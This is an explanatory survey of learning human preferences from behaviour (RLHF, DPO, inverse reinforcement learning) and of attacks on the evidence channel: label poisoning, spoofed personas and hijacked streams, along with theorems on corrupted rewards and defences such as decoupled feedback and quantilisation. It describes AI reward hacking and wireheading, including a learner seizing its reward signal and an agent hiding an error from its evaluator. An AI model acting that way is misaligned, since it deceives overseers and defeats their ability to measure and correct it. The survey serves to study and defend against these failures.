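# Security of learning human preferences from observed behaviour when the observation channel is manipulated

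## How preferences are inferred from records of behaviour, and how the records can be attacked

Preference inference means working out what people want from what they do. Economists, cognitive scientists and engineers all use it. Social networking sites, for example, use a person's past behaviour to choose the stories, advertisements and contacts that the person sees (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016, *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*). Engineers use the same principle to train robots from human demonstrations and chatbots from human ratings of their answers. In each case, the machine cannot observe preferences directly, so it takes a record of behaviour, such as a click, a vote or the path of a hand, and infers a preference that would explain it.

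Someone who can forge or alter records of behaviour, or take over their source, can change what a machine concludes about people's preferences without interfering with either the machine or the people. The observation channel is the route by which evidence about preferences reaches a learning system. How much an attack on this channel can achieve depends partly on what the system assumes about where its records come from.

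### From a choice to a preference

Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, and searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) takes measurements of a person's behaviour over time and infers the reward function that the person is optimising. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) takes this standard definition from Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell. For example, a machine that observes a household make coffee every morning might infer that coffee carries a high reward.

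The inference needs an assumption about how wishes turn into actions. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, call this assumption the behavioural model. The strictest version has people always choosing the best option, so that a single slip would rule out the truth. Designers therefore often prefer a noisily rational model, also known as the Boltzmann model, in which people choose better options more often but not always. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, build their account of reward learning on it. In its simplest form it reads:

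$$P(c \mid r) = \frac{e^{\beta r(c)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{\beta r(c')}}$$

Here $c$ is the option the person chose, $r$ is a candidate reward function, and the sum runs over every option the person could have chosen. The parameter $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks better options. At $\beta = 0$ the person picks at random, and as $\beta$ grows the probability of picking the best option approaches one. If there are two options and $\beta$ times the reward gap between them is 0.85, the person picks the better one about 70% of the time. The learner then applies Bayes' rule by multiplying the prior probability of each candidate reward function by the probability of the observed choice under that function, and rescaling the results to sum to one.

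Jeon and colleagues show that the same formula covers much more than deliberate feedback. A person who hits a robot's off switch could have done nothing, so the robot can infer that whatever it was about to do had a low reward. A neat row of shoes by the door is evidence that somebody wanted the shoes there. This breadth is convenient for designers, but it also gives attackers more ways to interfere, since anyone who can move the shoes can supply evidence. Another weakness is that the formula's denominator depends on which options the person had, and the learner often has to guess them. A wrong guess can spoil the inference even when every record is genuine.

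For a choice between two things, with $\beta$ absorbed into the reward scale, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\big(r(y_1) - r(y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The probability that someone prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ depends only on the difference between the two answers' rewards. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive this relationship by assuming that people's judgement is slightly erratic. Each option has a true reward, but the person perceives that reward plus a random error and chooses whichever option looks better at that moment.

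This formula turns comparisons into a reward model, a learned function that scores answers by how much people are expected to prefer them. Labellers mark the better of two answers to the same prompt, and a training algorithm adjusts the reward model to minimise the average of $-\log \sigma(r(\text{winner}) - r(\text{loser}))$. Each record influences the model with a weight of $\sigma(r(\text{loser}) - r(\text{winner}))$, which is large when the model's current ranking disagrees with the record. Suppose the case is clear-cut and the model already scores answer X three points above answer Y. Another genuine record favouring X has a weight of about 0.05, while a false record favouring Y has a weight of about 0.95, roughly twenty times as much. An honest mistake would have the same weight as a deliberate lie, but an attacker can choose which pairs to mislabel.

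Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses a reward model to train a language model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps: train a model that can follow a user's questions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. The last step usually includes a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, because the reward model is accurate only for answers similar to those that people judged. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which drops the separate reward model. The paper shows that the trained language model's probabilities, compared with those of the starting model, already define a reward, so the human comparisons can train the language model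 directly. DPO depends on the human records as much as RLHF does, and engineers have one less component to inspect for signs of tampering.

Preference learning is now one part of a longer training process. Lambert discusses it alongside reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) discusses GRPO, an algorithm that can score a group of answers with a fixed rule instead of a learned reward model. If no outside preference labels enter training, an attacker has none to corrupt. This protection can still fail if untrusted computers generate the answers, and it covers only what the rule can check. RLHF is used for qualities such as tact, which no known rule can check.

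In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a human and a robot both act and both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows the reward function. The human therefore has a reason to teach the reward function to the robot, which has a reason to learn it. In plain IRL, the robot only observes the human, and the method assumes that the human acts as if nobody were watching.

### Four ways for the evidence to arrive

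A fixed stream is a channel that the learner only reads, such as an archive of forum posts or the file of comparisons on which DPO normally runs. Rafailov and colleagues remark that practitioners would like to reuse public preference datasets rather than gather new judgements. Reuse saves money, but the trainer may know very little about who the labellers were and cannot ask them about records that look odd.

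A live log differs because the system's own actions affect what goes into it. For example, a recommender collects clicks only on the items it displays. The talk *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a loop of this kind for chatbots, in which users give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the developer trains the model to get more thumbs-up, and the cycle repeats with the new model. Companies have a reason to train on this feedback because they already hold large amounts of it and it costs them nothing.

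In a direct query, the learner or its operator asks an identified person a question. *Incentive Compatible Active Learning* (2019) formalises this as a series of choices between two outcomes. It separately requires that the algorithm learn accurately from truthful answers and that the person have an incentive to answer truthfully. Queries can also provide information that no archive contains. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) imagines training data in which happy people are rated highly and suffering people poorly, but which includes no mechanical dolls that imitate happiness. A safe learner would have to notice this gap and ask its operators about it.

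Close observation means recording one known person in detail over a long period, for instance by a robot that works beside its owner and senses each push on its arm. *Superintelligence 21*, a reading-group summary of part of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, describes an extreme case, proposed by the researcher Paul Christiano. A machine would be directed towards whatever a simulated person would report valuing after long reflection. The simulation would be defined as the simplest system that fits high-resolution data about a real person. Even these data pass through sensors and storage, and an attacker can tamper with both.

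### Poisoning, spoofing and hijacking

Poisoning means adding or altering some of the records from which a system learns. The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines data poisoning similarly, as controlling a subset of the training data by inserting or modifying samples. Altering preference labels takes fewer changes than adding them. Suppose 100 labellers compare the same two answers and 70 of them choose the first. The Bradley-Terry model then fits a reward gap of $\ln(70/30)$, or about 0.85. An attacker who can flip existing labels erases that gap with 20 flips, whereas an attacker who can only add labels needs 40 new ones. Neither attacker can easily steer the final system precisely. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) notes that preference labels are discrete and that their effect on the trained model is less direct and harder to predict than that of a falsified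 numerical reward.

Spoofing means producing records that appear to come from people who did not produce them. It is often a means of poisoning, but the deception is about authorship. A post in favour of a policy may be well argued and even correct, and still mislead a learner that counts it as another citizen's opinion. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes how a single operator could run thousands of AI personas, each with its own memory and writing style, that like one another's posts to create the appearance of wide agreement. Such personas can evade older detection methods, which look for accounts that behave too much alike, by varying their vocabulary and posting times. Much of the paper is explicitly a forecast, but it also describes current activity by the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which copies articles across hundreds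 of domains that few humans visit. According to the paper, the network's main audience is the web crawlers that gather text for language models.

In hijacking, the attacker takes control of the observation channel and chooses every record it carries, so a statistical filter has no majority of genuine records to rely on. An attacker who steals an administrator's password may therefore defeat a learning rule that was proved robust to a certain share of bad records. Research on machine-learning security covers only part of this threat. NIST leaves attacks on the platforms that host AI systems out of its taxonomy and assigns them to traditional cybersecurity.

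### Who might attack

Most people picture the attackers as outsiders, such as a foreign government, a company promoting a product, or a prankster. Outsiders have no legitimate role in the channel and usually have to work through forged accounts or purchased access.

The people whose preferences the system is learning can also attack it, without forging any records, by misreporting what they prefer. A labeller who expects the system to average everyone's views, for example, has a reason to exaggerate. Economists call a rule strategyproof if no participant can gain by misreporting preferences, and *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that two methods for learning from diverse labellers are not strategyproof. With one of them, a single strategic labeller can, in the worst case, bring the total benefit to all labellers close to zero when a policy with nearly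 the maximum benefit was available. The proof doesn't show how often this happens, but it does mean that checking every labeller's identity would not be enough to prevent such attacks.

Whoever runs the channel decides what goes into the record and which accounts count as real. They can falsify the record outright, but they can also distort it in subtler ways. Schroeder and colleagues observe that fake accounts can inflate the engagement figures on which a platform's revenue depends, so a platform may have little incentive to remove them. If a learner treats the platform's log as a neutral measurement, the effects of that incentive carry over into the preferences it infers.

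The learner itself can also interfere with the records, though this is the least intuitive case. Soares notes that a sufficiently capable system rewarded through a signal would behave as intended only until it could take control of that signal. Interference can also be less drastic. In an example from *Challenges with Partial Observability of Human Evaluators in Reward Learning* (2024), an AI agent makes an error while installing software and hides it. The human evaluator, who cannot see the error, prefers that run to one in which the error was visible. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) shows that whether a learner has any incentive to interfere depends partly on how the human makes choices.

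### Noise, irrationality and manipulation

Records can be misleading even when no one has attacked them. Labellers get tired, questions are hard, and experts disagree. The noisily rational model accounts for such errors through $\beta$, and if they are independent and the model is roughly right, more data will average them out.

Irrationality does not average out in this way. Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. After observing a thousand cigarettes, a naive learner would be very sure that this person prefers to smoke. They address the problem by including such weaknesses in the model of behaviour. In one of their test cases, an agent ends up at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. A learner whose model omits temptation concludes that the agent prefers doughnuts, whereas one whose model includes it assigns a probability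 of 0.59 to a preference for the café, since the agent gave in when the doughnuts were close by. Skalse and Abate show that such repairs are never complete. They find that the noisily rational model tolerates moderate errors about how people choose, but that none of the three standard models tolerates a wrong assumption about how heavily people discount the future.

An attacker can study the learner's assumptions and choose records that exploit them, whereas a smoker's habit does not change because a researcher has modelled it. The learner cannot always tell an attack from an ordinary human lapse, because a tired labeller, a tempted shopper and a paid forger can all leave exactly the same record.

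### A park or a car park

A learner's conclusions can depend heavily on whether it allows for an attack, as a small example shows. A town must choose between a park (A) and a car park (B), and a system reads residents' posts to find out which the majority wants. Before reading any posts, it treats A and B as equally likely to be the majority's choice. Each genuine post matches that choice with probability 0.7, independently of the others.

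Ten posts arrive, all for B. Each multiplies the odds in favour of B by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, so together they give odds of $(7/3)^{10}$, about 4,780 to 1. A learner that trusts its channel would then be almost certain of B.

Now let the learner allow a 1% chance that someone has captured the stream and posts B whatever the residents want. The ten posts could have come about in two ways, and the odds become

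$$\frac{0.99 \times 0.7^{10} + 0.01}{0.99 \times 0.3^{10} + 0.01} \approx 3.8$$

A suspicion of one in a hundred has cut the odds from thousands to less than four. Further posts for B make things worse:

| Posts, all for B | Odds for B if the stream is trusted | Odds for B with a 1% prior chance of capture | Probability that the stream is captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 to 1 | 2.3 to 1 | 2% |
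| 5 | 69 to 1 | 14 to 1 | 11% |
| 10 | 4,780 to 1 | 3.8 to 1 | 42% |
| 20 | 23 million to 1 | 1.08 to 1 | 96% |

The odds peak at five posts and then fall back towards even. Genuine residents disagree often enough that twenty identical posts in a row would be very unlikely whichever option they preferred, so the most likely explanation is a captured stream, which carries no information about the residents. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) works out the same effect for a Roman pot of uncertain origin, using a laboratory test with a 30% error rate and a 1% chance that the pot belongs to a batch on which the test is useless. Confidence there also peaks at five unanimous results. The paper adds that if useless batches came more often from one region, a long unanimous run would become evidence for that region. The same can happen with the town's posts, because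 a car-park developer has more reason to fake support when residents oppose the plan. If capture is four times as likely in that case, a long enough run of posts for B becomes evidence that residents prefer the park, with the odds approaching 4 to 1 as the run grows.

If nine posts favour B and one favours A, the learner can rule out an attacker who always posts B, and the odds for B jump to about 880 to 1. An attacker who knows this will write a few posts for A. How well the learner's caution protects it therefore depends on which attacker behaviours it has considered.

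A separate source of evidence helps more reliably. Suppose the operator reaches one resident by a trusted route that the attacker does not control, and that this resident's answer also matches the majority's wish with probability 0.7. In the twenty-post case, an answer of B multiplies the odds for the car park by the full 7/3, from 1.08 to about 2.5 to 1. An answer of A reverses the odds to about 2.2 to 1 for the park, despite the twenty posts for the car park.

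## What can be learned when the signal itself may be false

The learner in the car-park example could reason about a captured stream because it knew from the start how often genuine posts match the majority's wish, how likely capture was, and what an attacker would post. Few real learners know this much. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) worked out how much a learner can still find out when it knows less, and which sources of evidence help it most.

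"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" treats four failures as a single problem. A program trained on a boat-racing game circles in a lagoon, hitting the same targets for points, and loses every race. A house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then shows the maximum. A more capable robot takes over its reward channel and gives itself full reward. A robot that learns by watching a person misreads what the person does in one place and so overestimates the value of that place. In all four cases, a reading does not match what it was meant to measure. The same mathematics applies whether the cause is a bug, a broken sensor, an outsider or the learner itself.

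### True reward and observed reward

The model extends the Markov decision process, the standard description of a learner that acts step by step. There is a finite set of states, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state for each action. A true reward function $R$ gives every state a number between 0 and 1, which stands for how much people want the learner to be there. The corrupt reward version adds a corruption function $C$, which turns the true reward of a state into the number that the learner observes:

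$$\hat R(s) = C_s\big(R(s)\big)$$

In the shower, $C_s$ turns every true reward into 1, while in a state with a working sensor it leaves the reward unchanged. The corruption function can differ from state to state but stays the same over time, so the observed reward in the shower is 1 on every visit, and the error never averages out as noise would.

Performance is measured as regret, the true reward that a learner misses by not knowing which world it is in. If $G_t(\pi)$ is the total true reward that a policy $\pi$ can expect over $t$ steps, then

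$$\text{Reg}(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} G_t(\pi') - G_t(\pi)$$

Worst-case regret is the regret in whichever possible world is least favourable to the policy. Its average per step ranges from 0, when the learner does as well as it would have with full knowledge, to 1, when it misses everything it could have gained. A worst-case measure suits security because an attacker will try to bring about the least favourable world.

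### A world and its mirror image

If a learner cannot rule out any reward function or any corruption function, the paper's no-free-lunch theorem shows that every policy has a worst-case regret at least half that of the worst possible policy. This bound holds however the learner processes its observations.

The proof pairs each world with a mirror image. Take any world with true reward $R$ and corruption function $C$. In its mirror image the true reward is $R^-(s) = 1 - R(s)$, so the best states become the worst, and the corruption function is $C^-_s(x) = C_s(1-x)$. The learner has ruled nothing out, so the mirror world is also possible. There it observes

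$$C^-_s\big(1 - R(s)\big) = C_s\big(R(s)\big) = \hat R(s)$$

The two reversals cancel, so the learner sees the same observations in both worlds and behaves the same way in both. But a step that earns $x$ in one world earns $1-x$ in the other, so a policy that earns a total of $G$ over $t$ steps in the first world earns $t - G$ in the second.

Let $M$ and $m$ be the largest and smallest totals that any policy could collect in the first world. The learner's regret there is $M - G$. In the mirror world the best possible total is $t - m$, so the learner's regret is $(t - m) - (t - G) = G - m$. The two regrets add to $M - m$ whatever the policy does, so at least one is $(M-m)/2$ or more. Since $M - m$ is the largest regret any policy could have in the first world, choosing the world where this gap is widest gives the theorem.

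For example, a robot can either shower or bake cakes, and its sensor shows a reward of 1 for showering and 0 for baking. Either both readings are correct or they are swapped. If the robot spends a fraction $f$ of its time in the shower, its average regret is $1-f$ if the readings are correct and $f$ if they are swapped. The lowest average regret it can guarantee is one half, which it could also guarantee by tossing a coin and ignoring the sensor.

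Everitt and colleagues do not find this surprising, because a learner that allows for every kind of corruption cannot connect its readings to the truth. The theorem is useful because it shows that designers must state what connection they are assuming. *Global Coherence* (2026), a paper about teams of AI agents, proves a more general form of the pairing argument. If $k$ worlds look alike and each calls for a different action, no randomised choice can guarantee a success probability above $1/k$. Adding agents, messages or rounds of reasoning does not raise this limit, but a query helps if its answer would differ between the worlds. A learner that has only a hijacked archive faces the same limit, however long it analyses the archive.

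### Reward as evidence

Everitt and colleagues next make the problem easier by assuming that the designers have secured certain safe states, for example in the laboratory, where readings are always correct, and that at most $q$ of the remaining, risky states are corrupt. They considered assuming instead that every reading is off by only a small amount, but all of their examples violate that assumption. In the shower example, the observed reward can be 1 when the true reward is 0.

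They also assume an easy environment, in which the learner can reach any state from any other, can stay in any state, and has many good states to find. At least half the risky states must have a true reward of at least 0.5, at least a tenth must have a true reward of at least 0.9, and so on.

Under these conditions an ordinary reinforcement learner, which maximises observed reward, still fails whenever the highest reading is false. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) gives a condition that guarantees this failure. Suppose a manipulative action is always available and always produces the maximum reading of 1, while honest work produces at most $r$ per step on average, with $r$ below 1. The manipulative action then beats honest work by at least $1 - r$ in every state, however much weight the learner gives to the future. Getting better at the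 task can raise $r$ and narrow the gap, but the gap remains as long as $r$ is below 1.

A more careful learner treats the reading only as evidence. It holds beliefs about which worlds are likely, updates them on what it observes, and maximises expected *true* reward. If it decides that the shower's reading is probably false, it stays out of the shower. The paper proves that even in a forgiving environment with few corrupt states, this learner's worst-case regret can be as bad as the ordinary learner's. With $n$ risky states, the time-averaged regret of both can reach $1 - 1/n$.

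Suppose ten rooms have sensors that show 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0. The learner knows that at most two sensors are wrong but cannot find out which. After visiting every room, it must settle in one. It might distrust the 1.0 reading and pick the room that shows 0.9. But the readings would be the same if that room were really worth 0.1 and the room showing 0.1 were really worth 1, with only those two sensors wrong. The learner would then make the same choice and lose 0.9 on every step forever. If it had chosen a different room, a different pair of faults would have caused the same loss. The proof requires only that the learner's prior beliefs make it prefer one room to all the others once it has seen the readings, which nearly all priors do.

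Treating reward as evidence can still be useful despite the theorem. By definition, this learner does as well as possible on average over the worlds it believes in, so no other policy has a higher expected reward if its beliefs are accurate. But somebody who knows those beliefs can work out which room it will choose and corrupt that one. The suspicious learner in the town was vulnerable in the same way to an attacker who mixed in a few posts for the park.

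### Checking one place from another

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a learner observes a state's reward only while in that state. If the sensor is broken there, no other observation can contradict a false report of high reward. Decoupled feedback removes this restriction. A learner in state $s$ receives a report about a randomly drawn state $s'$, which may be different from $s$. The report, written $\hat R_s(s')$, gives the value of $s'$ as observed from $s$, and is blank if $s'$ cannot be observed from $s$. A state now counts as corrupt if any non-blank report received *in* that state is false.

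Missing readings are easier to handle than false ones. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) studies learners whose reward is sometimes hidden, for instance because the supervisor has left the room. The task has not changed, and the learner knows that it is missing information, whereas a learner that receives a false reading has no such warning.

The paper's smallest example has two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and a learner that knows at most one state is corrupt. An ordinary learner observes a reward of 0 while in the first state and 1 while in the second. A decoupled learner receives reports about both states from each state, and all of them give 0 for the first state and 1 for the second. The table shows how many states would have to be corrupt for each possible pair of true rewards to fit these observations.

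| True rewards of the two states | Corrupt states needed, ordinary learner | Corrupt states needed, decoupled learner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | none | none |
| 0 and 0 | one | two |
| 1 and 1 | one | two |
| 1 and 0 | two | two |

Since at most one state is corrupt, the ordinary learner can rule out only the last row, leaving three possibilities. The decoupled learner can rule out every row except the first, which identifies both true rewards.

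This works because the two places happened to agree. If they had disagreed, the learner would have known that one of them was corrupt without knowing which. To be sure of the truth in every case it would need a third place to break the tie, and the general condition reflects this. A learner can find out the true reward of every state if, for each state, at least one of the following holds:

- some safe state has a view of it
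- more than $2q$ states have a view of it, where $q$ is the largest possible number of corrupt states.

The learner can trust a report from a safe state without checking any others. Otherwise, it takes a majority vote among reports from more than $2q$ states, where $q$ is the maximum number of corrupt states. At most $q$ of these reports are false, so more than $q$ are true. The true reports all agree because they describe the same fact, so the true value gets the majority. For example, if up to ten states could be corrupt, reports from 21 states are enough, even if all ten false reports support the same wrong answer.

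The learner still has to collect the reports. Everitt and colleagues prove that it can do so in a finite expected time by exploring at random until it has received a report about every state from every place where that state can be observed. Their upper limit on this expected time is $4D|A|^{2D}|S|^3$ steps, where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions and $D$ is the expected length of the fastest route between the two states furthest apart. For ten states, four actions and $D = 5$, this is about 21 billion steps. A sensible learner would explore more efficiently, but the proof does not guarantee that it would learn quickly. The proof does show that the average regret of the evidence-based learner, which could fail almost completely in the ten rooms, now falls to zero over time.

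### Which sources of evidence pass

Everitt and colleagues use the condition to compare four methods of learning what people want. One is learning from stories, in which a machine picks up human values from news reports, fairy tales, novels and films. Another is a version of semi-supervised reinforcement learning in which the learner occasionally receives a careful human evaluation of a situation.

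| Method | Where evidence about a state can reach the learner | Does it meet the condition? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | Only in that state | Only if no state is corrupt |
| CIRL, watching a supervisor act | In states a few steps away | Often not |
| Learning from stories | Almost anywhere the learner can hear a story | Realistically yes, by majority vote |
| Occasional careful evaluation | In a safe state such as the laboratory | Realistically yes, from a trusted report |

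"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" concludes that learning from stories and from careful evaluations is safest, that cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a borderline case, and that ordinary reinforcement learning is the most exposed to false signals. It says that combining sources should be safer still, and notes that people learn values from pleasure and pain, from watching others, from stories and from their parents' judgements.

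Stories rank above a supervisor because a learner in the kitchen, the garden or the laboratory can hear a story about the shower, and a fault in any one of those places spoils only what the learner hears there. A supervisor's choice gives information mainly about the states that the choice could lead to. Stories keep this advantage even though they are a fixed stream that the learner can't question, whereas a supervisor in the room is a known person reacting to what is happening.

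All of this assumes that corruption depends on where the learner is. That is reasonable for a faulty sensor, since a damp microphone in the cellar garbles every story heard there, whatever it is about, and none heard upstairs. The assumption fails for forgery. Suppose that a learner can hear stories in 1,001 places, at most ten of which have bad microphones. It needs 21 reports about each state and has 1,001, so it is well protected against bad microphones. But if one attacker writes all the stories about the shower, the learner hears the same false story in all 1,001 places, and the vote for it is unanimous. In the model's terms, $q$ has gone from 10 to 1,001. There are also no safe states left, because even a perfect microphone in the laboratory reproduces the false story.

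This case does not contradict the theorem, because the theorem's assumption no longer holds. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a learner cannot distinguish a world with no corruption from one in which every state is corrupt in a consistent way. They also suggest that irrational supervisors and mistaken evaluations probably need different assumptions. Their ranking compares how well each method copes with faults in the learner's own senses, so it should not be read as a ranking of resistance to attackers.

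Counting authors instead of places can repair the majority argument. If more than $2q$ separate authors describe each state and at most $q$ of them are dishonest, the honest authors outvote the dishonest ones. The learner must then know who the authors are, because an attacker who can invent authors can make $q$ as large as needed. The repair also requires honest authors to agree exactly, as uncorrupted reports do in the model. The town's residents did not agree exactly, since each genuine post matched the majority's wish only 70% of the time. The number of false records a learner can tolerate when honest records disagree must be calculated separately.

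Careful evaluation has a similar weak point. The laboratory protects the evaluation on its way to the learner, but doesn't prevent the evaluator from being deceived or bribed. Its advantage is that it only has to protect one trusted route, used occasionally, instead of an entire literature.

### A supervisor misread

Before the paper, researchers disagreed about whether CIRL was vulnerable. Some argued that a CIRL learner uses its observations only as evidence about what the person wants, so it has no incentive to corrupt them. Others replied that the learner observes only the consequences of the person's reward function, through a channel that can fail like any other. The paper gives an example in which the learner is deceived even though it has no incentive to deceive itself.

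The example has two abstract states, which can be pictured as a study and a hall. At each step the robot can go to the study, go to the hall, or wait for the person. If it waits in the study, it stays there whatever the person does. If it waits in the hall, the person can either pull it towards the study or hold it back. In Everitt and colleagues' setup, the robot then moves to the study with probability $1-p$ if pulled and $0.5-p$ if held back, where $p$ is unknown.

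In fact the person wants the robot in the study and pulls every time. But the robot's camera doesn't work properly in the hall, and every pull looks like a hold. The robot sees the person hold it back again and again, and about half the time it ends up in the study regardless. Two explanations fit:

- The person prefers the study, the camera is faulty in the hall, and $p = 0.5$. The person is really pulling, and a pull works half the time.
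- The person prefers the hall, the camera is fine, and $p = 0$. The person is really holding, and a hold fails half the time.

Both explanations predict exactly the same observations, so more watching will not distinguish between them. If the robot reasonably assumes that working cameras are more common than faulty ones, it adopts the second explanation. It then goes to the hall and stays there, which is the opposite of what the person wants, and its regret is as large as possible.

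The failure depends on the robot not knowing $p$. If it knew that $p$ was 0.5, it would know that a genuine hold never lets it slip into the study, so ending up there half the time would expose the fault. A learner that knows how people's actions affect the world can therefore check its own perception, and a designer who can supply this knowledge removes at least this form of the problem. The learnability condition also explains the failure, because all the evidence about either room comes from a single vantage point, the hall, which is corrupt.

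An obvious precaution is to trust an estimate only when several sources support it. *CIRL Wireheading*, a forum post that presented the example before the paper did, says this may help somewhat, but that the hall could be replaced with a cluster of corrupt states that all agree with one another. Having several sources is not enough because, under the majority condition, there must be more than twice as many sources as could be false.

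A reader of the post objected that the problem arises because the robot can go from the study to the hall and the person cannot send it there. The reply was that the robot could also wander into the hall by chance, and the example only requires that it can stay there. Another reader thought human error would make a better example than a bad camera. The post's author agreed that a person who acts irrationally in some state, for instance because of drugs or propaganda, could be modelled in much the same way. This extends the example from attacks on the robot's view of the person to attacks on the person. However, the hall example was considerably harder to construct than the shower example, and the paper acknowledges that CIRL learners may therefore be less vulnerable than ordinary ones.

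### Choosing at random among good options

Rich evidence is often unavailable, so the paper also considers quantilisation, an idea from the researcher Jessica Taylor. A quantilising learner explores until it has visited every state, lists the states whose observed reward is at least a threshold $\delta$, picks one at random and stays there. An attacker who corrupts only the best-looking state will certainly fool a learner that maximises observed reward, but will probably miss one that picks at random from a long list.

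In the forgiving environment, with at most $q$ corrupt states out of $|S|$, the best threshold is $\delta = 1 - \sqrt{q/|S|}$. The time-averaged regret is then at most

$$1 - \left(1 - \sqrt{q/|S|}\right)^2$$

If 0.1% of states are corrupt, the limit is about 0.06, compared with nearly 1 for the two learners in the ten-rooms argument. The protection weakens quickly as corruption spreads, with the limit rising to 0.19 when 1% of states are corrupt and 0.53 when 10% are. The protection also depends on good states being common. The paper gives a version for environments where the learner cannot simply stay put, but its guarantee can be much weaker, and the paper describes it as unsuitable for practical use.

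The paper also reports simulations on a five-by-five grid. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0. The grid had one, two or four goal tiles worth 0.9 each, and empty tiles were worth 0.1. Each learner ran 100 times, for a million steps per run. The table compares Q-learning, a standard algorithm that maximises observed reward, with a quantiliser whose threshold was 0.8. The last column gives a benchmark, which is the average true reward from picking one of the goal and corrupt tiles at random and staying on it.

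| Goal tiles | Q-learning: observed | Q-learning: true | Quantiliser: observed | Quantiliser: true | Random pick: true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.01 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.72 |

Observed reward barely distinguishes these learners. Q-learning gets high observed reward throughout but almost no true reward. The quantiliser does well with four goal tiles, although single runs varied widely because each depends on a random pick. With one goal tile, it did far worse than the random pick it is supposed to make, and lowering its threshold to 0.2 raised its true reward only to 0.38. The simulations therefore support quantilisation where good options are plentiful, but give little support elsewhere. They did not include decoupled feedback, which Everitt, Krakovna and Legg later tested in trained agents with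 other colleagues.

The quantiliser is protected because it chooses at random among destinations rather than actions. The grid experiment also included a softmax learner, which picks actions at random with a preference for those that look better, and its true reward never rose above 0.11. If many actions lead to the corrupt tile, a learner that chooses among actions at random still ends up there.

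More recent methods limit optimisation by keeping the learner close to behaviour that people already trust. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) describes one that assumes a known correlation $r$ between the observed and true rewards under a reference policy. It penalises the learner for departing from the states and actions that this policy usually visits, with a penalty proportional to $\sqrt{1-r^2}$. This factor is 0.44 for a correlation of 0.9 and 0.87 for a correlation of 0.5, so the penalty is larger when the signal is less reliable. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) similarly finds that, for language models, the harm from a wrong reward model grows with its error and with how weakly training penalises departures from the starting model. Averaging many reward models reduces the error under mild assumptions, but can't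 remove an error that they all share, such as one planted in their common training data.

Tightly limiting how far a policy can change can also prevent good behaviour. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) looked in several gridworlds for a penalty that would rank a policy trained on the true reward above both a safe, unimproved policy and one that exploited the false reward. In many cases no such penalty existed, because any setting strong enough to stop the exploit also ruled out the real improvement.

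### Other ways to tie the signal to the truth

The no-free-lunch theorem lets designers choose their assumption, and researchers have since tried several alternatives to safe states and a limit on $q$.

Some work assumes that false readings occur at random moments instead of in fixed places. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) assumes that, at each step, an adversary replaces the genuine reward with a fixed probability. This makes the learner's task much easier than in the shower example, where the false readings are tied to a place. As long as most readings in each state are genuine, the learner can recover the true reward by revisiting the state and discounting extreme values. *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (2026) lets the adversary falsify the next state as well as the reward. Everitt and colleagues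 had left open what happens when a learner cannot trust the signal that tells it which state it is in. The 2026 paper addresses that question for occasional corruption, but not for a state that is misreported on every visit.

Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes*, assume instead that true reward changes gradually. The designer supplies a measure of distance between states, and the true rewards of two states may differ by no more than that distance. A corrupt state then appears as a spike that clashes with its neighbours. Their algorithm ranks states by how badly they clash with the rest and removes the worst first until no clashes remain. On two small grids, a standard learner headed for a corrupt tile and collected a true reward of 48. With the detector, it reached the best possible score of 64 but needed roughly twice as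 many training episodes as a learner given the true rewards. The learner cross-checks readings from neighbouring states, so it does not need decoupled feedback to give it a second view of the same state. An attacker could defeat the detector by raising the readings gently across a whole neighbourhood, so that no spike appears.

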